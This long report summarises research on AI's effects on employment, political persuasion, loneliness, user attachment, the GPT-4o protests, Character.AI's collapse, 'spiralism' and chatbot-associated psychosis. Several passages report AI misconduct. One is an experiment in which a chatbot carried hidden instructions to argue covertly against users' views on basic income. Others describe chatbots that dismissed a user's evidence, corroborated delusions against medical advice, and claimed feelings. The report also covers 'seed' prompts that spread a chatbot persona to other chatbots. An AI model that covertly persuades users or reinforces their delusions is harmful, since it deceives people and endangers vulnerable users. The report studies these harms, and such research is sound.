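Such forecasts can prove wrong because students act on them. The economist Richard Freeman showed in the 1970s that engineering went through cycles in which poor starting salaries put students off, the resulting shortage of graduates a few years later raised salaries, and students came back. The same could happen with programming if companies still need programmers in 2030. If machines can do nearly all of the work by then, the students who chose another field will have been right about computer science, though their new field may be no safer.

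The fall in enrollment will also make later employment data harder to interpret. From about 2028, fewer young programmers will be looking for jobs, so their employment will drop even if employers want to hire as many as before.

### How the effects compare with expectations

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Acemoglu, who helped build the task model, expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, a period that, like Amodei's, has not ended.

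| Outcome | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI at work | Rose, as most people expected | Larger than LEAP's experts forecast for 2025 | Sooner |
| Entry-level office jobs | Down, as Amodei predicted | Far less than half | Open until 2030 |
| Job cuts reported by firms | Some, as managers expected | 14% of respondents, against 32% who had expected cuts | Slower |
| Total employment | Little change, as most forecasters expected | Small | On schedule |

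The job-cut figures that Rike and Buchanan report come from successive surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey. Managers were forecasting only a year ahead for their own firms, yet more than twice as many expected cuts as later reported them.

Entry-level hiring has so far moved in the direction Amodei forecast. But if interest rates and remote work caused most of the decline, it would be little evidence of how well he judged AI.

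Even the direction of the effect on beginners was not obvious in advance. Chatbots can make beginners more useful to employers, but they can also let experienced workers manage without them, and this second effect may be stronger in American offices. Early experiments found that chatbots helped inexperienced workers most, and a forecaster might reasonably have concluded that employers would want more of them. But the experiments measured how well people did a task, so they could not show whom a firm would hire.

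### Whether small effects now mean small effects later

A small effect on total employment so far is only weak evidence about what would happen if machines matched people at nearly everything. Suppose one theory is that people will always keep some necessary work, and another is that employment will hold up until machines take over the last bottleneck tasks, then collapse. Both predict little change in 2026. If the chance of this outcome was 90% under the first theory and 80% under the second, someone who had thought the theories equally likely should now give the first a 53% chance.

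The data are more informative about how quickly AI affects employment. Most Danish employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots within two years, yet pay and hours had not changed, so slow adoption cannot be the whole reason for the delay. Firms also have to find ways to turn saved time into fewer workers or more output. This counts against forecasts in which jobs disappear as soon as a capable model goes on sale. But the Danish records end in December 2024 and the ADP records in June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra. Most of the use they cover was of chatbots that needed a person to direct each step.

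Young Americans have also been able to turn to occupations less exposed to AI. In the ADP sample, the decline in exposed occupations cut total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about six percentage points, and growth in less exposed occupations offset about four of those points. If machines could do nearly every job, few such occupations would remain for people to move into or for researchers to compare with the exposed ones.

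## What experiments show about persuasion, attachment and political preferences

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who talks to a chatbot or reads a warning about automation and jobs. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is probably the reason. Employment records rarely allow such a clear comparison. Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions in minutes and make them attached to it within weeks. There is much less evidence that warnings about automation change what people want from their governments.

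### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can out-argue people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with AI about something non-political.

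AI moved opinions about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how much human persuaders moved them and how much larger AI's effect was.

| Persuader | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
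| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

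AI won largely because it writes much faster than people. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. None of the experiments tested speech, which would prevent AI from delivering 300 words in a second.

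The fourth experiment tested behavior. Participants talked to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. The sums were very small, so this is weak evidence about large donations or votes.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A test using a new offer of £1 found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

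### From one conversation to an election

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conversations where people mostly talked about whatever they liked, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to argue. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

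After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

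Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and a shift of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 64% of it. In a hypothetical vote on a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, covert argument would have shifted 1% of the votes and the open conversation 21%. The 1% estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

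Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it comes up easily in conversations about work and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about it. After five weeks only a third had, so they added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never saw UBI mentioned.

The rarity of the intended argument explains only part of the small effect. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to encounter it. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who encountered it, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

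The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterward, while they might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. But the covert effect was only 0.10 standard deviations even among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up UBI within the previous 24 hours. This is a rough check, because those people may differ from the rest.

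Voters have to agree to a persuasive conversation before it can affect an election. Suppose 5% of voters talk at length with a party's chatbot, and it wins over 20% of them. The party gains 1% of the vote. If only a seventh of the effect lasts until election day, roughly the share that lasted in Hackenburg's follow-up, the gain is 0.14%. If the rival party's chatbot is equally persuasive and reaches as many people, neither party gains.

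Few people seem to seek such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only 0.01%. This may help explain why the wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted is so hard to find, though the figures don't cover fake accounts on social media.

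Still, a shift of 1% could decide a close election, and several things could make the effect larger. People may start asking chatbots for political advice more often. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated open conversations add up. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not guarantee a fair contest, because the company that supplies both sides could make its model better at defending some positions than others.

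A company that tried this secretly would risk losing customers. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. However, they used it as much as the others during the experiment. Outsiders could check for bias by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

### Chatbots and loneliness

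In one of the largest trials of how chatbots affect loneliness, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

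Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever voice and topic the researchers had assigned them. Participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation does not show that chatbots harm people. Heavy use may leave less time for friends, but someone who has just moved to a new city may also talk to a chatbot more because they are already lonely. Because everybody used a chatbot, the trial also couldn't show whether they would have been less lonely without one.

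Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could miss a small effect on loneliness. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

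UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day, they texted another new student, texted a chatbot called Sam that was designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood and showed more empathy than the human partners, but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student.

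Chatbots may relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it in the longer run. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the chatbot probably did not cause most of the longer-term decline.

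Results may also differ for people who are very isolated, unlike most first-semester students, who have plenty of chances to meet people. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Those who used Replika for up to five months became less lonely than those who received standard psychological support.

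### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Companies can make a chatbot warmer or colder. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what difference this makes. The researchers produced five versions of a model by adjusting its internal activity directly, which gave finer control than written instructions. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship with the user, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in becoming closer. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

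In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and people found the warmest one less appealing.

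About 23% of participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependency. They calculate that this pattern would be about four percentage points more common among people given a warm version than among those given a cold one, or one extra case for every 23 people. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and participants were sadder partly because the trial was about to end.

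Using a warm version of the AI for four weeks made no detectable difference to people's depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being, but it did change their beliefs about AI. Those who used a warm version scored 5 points higher on a measure of belief that AI really is conscious, and 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed. A single conversation had no effect on belief that AI really is conscious, so an experiment lasting an afternoon would not have detected that change.

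The findings also suggest how competition might change chatbots. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat colder than the version that produced the most attachment. A company that wanted more attachment could therefore make its chatbot warmer, although the ratings suggest that it could also make the chatbot too warm.

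### Two weeks without AI

Most people use chatbots for work and information rather than company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this use affects their social lives. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day.

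People who went without AI for two weeks ended up less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to make someone in the middle of a group less lonely than 54% of it. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking AI. Their general mood and working hours did not change detectably.

This result is compatible with the trials of companion chatbots. Using Replika for ten minutes a day adds a conversation to someone's day, whereas blocking AI removes a source of help and gives them a reason to ask another person. The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which may be why it does not appear in trials of new users.

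The evidence has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though adjusting for this gave similar results. Participants knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, although recorded ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly between them. If that lasting effect is real, it may have come from new habits with other people.

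Longer studies usually don't assign participants at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being and less contact with people. But only 37% answered the second survey, and people may have kept using the service because their friendships were already failing.

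The trials suggest that AI can reduce contact between people. Most of LEAP's experts also expect people's ability to form meaningful relationships to decline, but none of the trials measured that ability.

### Fear for jobs and demands on government

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments, released in 2019 and published in 2022, to test whether people who learn that machines threaten their jobs blame immigration and trade less and ask the government to help workers adapt. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that making people more aware of automation neither reduced their opposition to globalization nor increased their support for preparing workers. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs.

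That earlier experiment predates ChatGPT, but a newer one had a similar result. Zhang and Anil Menon showed people different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

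The forecasts hardly changed people's expectations, so the experiment could not show the effect of a large change. If a warning convinces 5 of every 100 people that their job is at risk, and half of those 5 start to support retraining, support rises by 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 4 points, so the researchers would probably not detect the increase. People may react much more strongly when their employer has just replaced half the staff in their office than when they have read a paragraph about the risk.

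Opposite reactions can also average out to zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information made people less worried, because many had started out more pessimistic than the research justified. It made some people want more from the government and others less, depending on their earlier beliefs. A forecaster who knew only that people would become less worried could not have predicted which policies would gain support.

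Party loyalty also affects how people respond to technological threats to their jobs. In American experiments reported in *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022), researchers told people how exposed their jobs were to technology. Republicans became slightly more supportive of Republican candidates, whether their exposure was high or low. So did independents whose jobs were less exposed. If fear for one's own job were the main cause, independents with more exposed jobs should have shifted more than those with less exposed jobs.

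In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults try generative AI. Trying it did not make them feel more at risk, but it made them like the technology more and support progressive social policy more. They may have been thinking about other people's jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, measured perceived threats to people's own jobs and to society separately. In Denmark and especially India, people who actively used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own jobs but a smaller one to society. This is a correlation, and people in threatened jobs may use AI more.

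Some attitudes may be hard to shift because people already hold them. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue despite expectations that it would transform work. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents knew little about AI, were widely pessimistic about its effects on jobs and already wanted government action. The researchers also recorded whether people signed real petitions, which is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer.

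### Effects that reach everyone

Like the comparison of Danish workplaces, a randomized trial misses any effect that reaches both groups. When Zhao's participants gave up AI, they could turn to friends who were still used to being asked for help. If everyone relied on AI for years, friends might become less willing or able to help. Two weeks without AI would then reduce loneliness less, even though AI had done more to cause it. Randomizing whole towns would only partly solve this, because residents would still talk to outsiders and use the same apps.

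Customs also take longer to form than the eight weeks that the longest randomized treatment lasted. A teenager who has had a chatbot for company since the age of ten may expect different things from friends than an adult who tries one for a month. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up with chatbots, and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people who don't already use AI are becoming harder to find.

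Political preferences also depend on the social setting. Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because politicians had said little about it, which left more people open to persuasion. Once party leaders take sides, many voters may follow them, as Macy's participants did when they could see which party had backed a position. Experiments with warnings about automation can measure how voters respond to a message, but parties decide which messages voters hear and whom to blame. In regions where industrial robots have already replaced workers, people have lived with the losses and heard politicians explain them for years before voting.

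Companies' choices are only partly predictable. Competition should push companies to make their AI systems warm if warmth keeps customers, and to avoid political manipulation that users would notice. But an owner who cares more about politics than profit could accept losing customers, and we can't estimate how likely that is from trials of ordinary users.

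## How people have reacted emotionally and culturally

In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked a keyword out of the user's message and built a reply around it, so a complaint about "my mother" might produce a request to hear more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that people found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief use of a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

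Anyone who had read that book could have predicted that people would grow more attached to better chatbots and that some would be led to strange beliefs, but not which product people would fight to keep, who would come to believe what, or how many people would be affected.

### How many people turn to chatbots for company

Also in 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer could one day treat several hundred therapy patients an hour. In recent surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States, roughly 25% to 50% of respondents said they used chatbots for their mental health, though the American surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 13- to 17-year-olds, a quarter of whom had used chatbots for mental health support.

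Records of what people type suggest much less emotional use than surveys do. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role-play. These figures are compatible with the surveys, which count people rather than messages. If someone sends 50 messages a week and one is about a quarrel with a friend, only 2% of their messages are personal, but a survey counts them as a person who uses chatbots for support. LEAP's figure of 6% of American adults counts only those who use AI daily for companionship or support. Someone who predicted in 2020 that "many people" would confide in machines by now was right on any of these measures, but a predicted percentage could be checked only if it specified which measure it referred to.

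### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend," according to press reports quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to some people, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying users.

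On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The protests grew larger than those in August, but the company went ahead on February 13. Anyone who expected protests to work again because they had worked in August would have been wrong.

Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X. Lai read 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% were about depending on it for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to the end of March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement (a post could count in two categories). Wu used a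 language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

Attachment was the most common reason, but far from the only one. Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private grief into a campaign about rights. Posts that complained of coercion did use the language of rights more often, but this correlation can't show what caused the campaign.

The number of protesters was small. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that wrote about ten posts each. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so Wu's accounts were fewer than one user in 100,000. Many others may have been upset without posting. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said 0.1% of users were using the model each day, which could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. By then, only paying users could choose it. The posts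 are good evidence that some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but they don't reliably show how many.

The complaints also don't establish what had changed in the software. Users called the newer models "cold," "robotic" and "soulless," but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of OpenAI's models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. The users may have been reacting to a difference in style that empathy ratings don't capture, or to losing something familiar.

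Similar reactions had occurred before 2025. In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users described the change as the death of their partner. Another companion service, Soulmate, closed the same year, and its users grieved too. The 2025 reaction surprised people because it involved ChatGPT, a general assistant that many people used for spreadsheets, while most earlier research concerned apps and robots sold as companions. OpenAI had also presented the change as a routine upgrade.

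### The fall of Character.AI

In 2023, investors valued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, at $1 billion. Several families later sued, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits helped make children's use of chatbots a political issue, but allegations can't show how often such harm occurs or what part a chatbot played. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

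Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and gave users a link to support resources in case the news upset them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company's court filings describe its legal costs as enormous but the business as unsustainable even without them. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with its debts of more than $50 million, which Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* links to high development costs.

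*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the company's December auction with an offer of more than $32 million and plans to keep the service running. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts. Disney, which demanded in 2025 that Character.ai stop using its characters, will pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8, and state regulators object to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million, or about $1.20 an account.

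Millions of people opened Character.AI accounts, and some became deeply attached to its chatbots, but users did not pay enough to cover the cost of the computing. The argument that competition will make companion chatbots warmer or more flattering assumes that keeping users is profitable, which it wasn't for Character.AI. Koebler regards the collapse as what critics of AI had long predicted. But those critics had predicted that AI companies in general would spend more than they earned, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue was growing several-fold over the same years.

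### Do people think chatbots are conscious?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts about whether people would believe that machines think. He expected that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That was plainly false in 2000. He was right about the direction of change, but his date was at least 25 years too early. People now routinely say that a chatbot is "thinking", and ChatGPT's interface uses the word, but anyone who claims in public that a machine really thinks can still expect an argument.

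Saying that an AI is conscious is a stronger claim than saying it thinks, and survey results on AI consciousness depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report that one in five American adults believed in 2023 that some AI systems were already sentient. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans in 2023 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of experience, and 67% gave it at least some possibility of being conscious. People who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings. Using it may change people's beliefs, as chatbot use did in Kirk's four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, or people who think it has a mind may enjoy talking to it more.

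People can give a rating slightly above zero without committing to anything. Refusing to delete a chatbot's memory or campaigning for its rights would be stronger evidence that they hold the belief. The philosopher Jonathan Birch warned in 2024 that societies could split over whether AI systems have feelings. So far, only small groups have acted as though the question were urgent.

### Spiralism

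The most surprising of these groups appeared in spring 2025, when users, mostly of GPT-4o, reported that a named character had "awakened" in their chatbot. The chatbot's text was full of spirals, recursion, mirrors and flames. Many users then opened Reddit accounts or revived old ones to post long manifestos that the chatbot had written, and some called themselves and the chatbot a "dyad." They also shared "seeds," short prompts meant to produce a similar character in someone else's chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), the main early account, calls the resulting quasi-religion "spiralism." When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, they worked about half the time.

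Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April. The rise came before the late-April update that many people blamed, which OpenAI withdrew because it made GPT-4o too flattering. The cause is still uncertain, but Lopez suspects an update from March 27, with a new memory feature as another possibility.

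Nobody seems to have foreseen who would be affected. The people Lopez lists range from grandmothers and teenage boys to successful software developers. Heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more likely to be affected. Sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to, which surprised Lopez. Lopez formed these impressions from people who posted online, without comparing them to similar people who didn't. Lopez had 115 confirmed cases and guessed, without much confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in total. Even the higher number would be about one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

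Two earlier predictions came close. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots and their users would develop shared stories about what chatbots are. He told Collier that he accepted spiralism as one example, but he did not claim to have foreseen the feedback loop in which users post a chatbot's text online and later models train on it. In March 2025, just before the boom, Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published an argument that chatbot characters would spread if they got people to copy their text. He described how seeds work but did not mention spirals.

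The spirals may have been more predictable than they look. In Music Lab, identical worlds produced different hits because early listeners influenced later ones. In Spiralism, by contrast, people who had never met reported very similar imagery, partly because they were all using the same model. The cases were not fully independent, since users also passed seeds to each other. In tests Anthropic published in May 2025, two copies of a Claude model left to talk freely to each other also tended to drift toward spiritual themes. A company that had run thousands of long conversations with GPT-4o before releasing the March update might have seen the spirals coming, though it couldn't have known how many people would take them seriously.

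A year later, spiralism had become a business. In *Spiralware*, Pollak describes a market in apps that offer "awakening" or conversations with one's higher self. One of the first was The Architect, a custom version of ChatGPT that the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant announced to some 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It began as a free chatbot and is now a premium feature on a streaming service. In May 2026, Grant led paying pilgrims around Stonehenge and Glastonbury, where they gathered around a phone to consult it. Pollak, who studies AI-related delusions, thinks many of these experiences are harmless or even valuable. Lopez also found that psychosis was the exception.

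### Delusions linked to chatbot use

Newspapers have reported on people who, after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, became convinced that they had made a great discovery or were being persecuted. Some were hospitalized, and a few died. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed records of such conversations and found that the idea of a sentient AI came up repeatedly. In one conversation, the user cited articles and friends' views as evidence against the idea, and the chatbot's replies dismissed them.

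The reports are vivid, but they can't show how common the problem is. If a billion people use chatbots, something that happens to one in a million will happen to 1,000 people, enough for years of news stories. Two teams have therefore searched hospital records. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The Danish team found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism, and 38 cases that appeared harmful, according to DistilINFO. OpenAI published its own estimate in October 2025.

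| Source | Who was covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients at one American center | Psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen (28 patients) | 0.013% |
| Danish team | Patients with mental illness | Harm of several kinds, mostly worse delusions (38 cases) | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |

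Bergson and colleagues say that OpenAI's figure agrees with theirs, but OpenAI's is five times as high and measures something different. OpenAI's figure is 0.07% of 800 million users, or 560,000 people. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a company with 800 million users would see signs of psychosis every week even if its product affected no one.

The hospital figures are probably too low, because doctors record chatbot use only if somebody mentions it. They will also rise as doctors learn to ask, whether or not the problem is growing. For *In Search of AI Psychosis* (2025), Alexander surveyed about 4,000 of his readers, asking whether they or anyone close to them had been affected. He estimated between one case a year per 100,000 people and one per 10,000, depending on how strictly he defined a case. His readers are not typical of the public, but all of these sources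 suggest that severe cases are rare.

Clinicians can say less about cause. Among Bergson's 28 patients, chatbot use mostly seemed to amplify existing or emerging symptoms. It appeared to trigger new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first episode of psychosis. That may mean people are especially vulnerable at that stage, or that someone who is becoming ill stops sleeping and spends the night talking to a chatbot. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, but by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors had begun to hear about the problem.

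In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. He had also taken drugs, and they treat the chatbot as one of several factors. The review *The Parallel Consultation* notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject; six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users.

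This is nevertheless the emotional outcome that was best predicted. In August 2023, before any of the well-known cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost's summary, he reasoned that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a tension that could feed a delusion. He identified the group at risk and a mechanism but did not estimate how many people would be affected. He later led the Danish study, so he has been collecting evidence for his own hypothesis. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he calls for case reports and further research to test it.

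### Judging the same work differently

People like a piece of work less when they believe a machine made it. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery had people rate poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Readers who weren't told who wrote the poems generally preferred the imitations, which were easier to understand. Readers who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower, whoever had actually written it.

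A forecaster could have known about this penalty long before ChatGPT. In 2009, the neuroscientist Ulrich Kirk and colleagues published an experiment in which people rated abstract pictures as less attractive when they were labeled as computer-generated than when they were labeled as coming from a gallery. It is less clear whether the penalty will last. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Saying that AI had written a piece of creative writing lowered its ratings by about 6%. The researchers tried many ways of reducing the penalty, but none worked reliably. It also didn't fade over those 15 months, although people were using AI much more by the end. However, the experiments ended well before the current models came out, and people who grow up with AI-made stories may not mind them.

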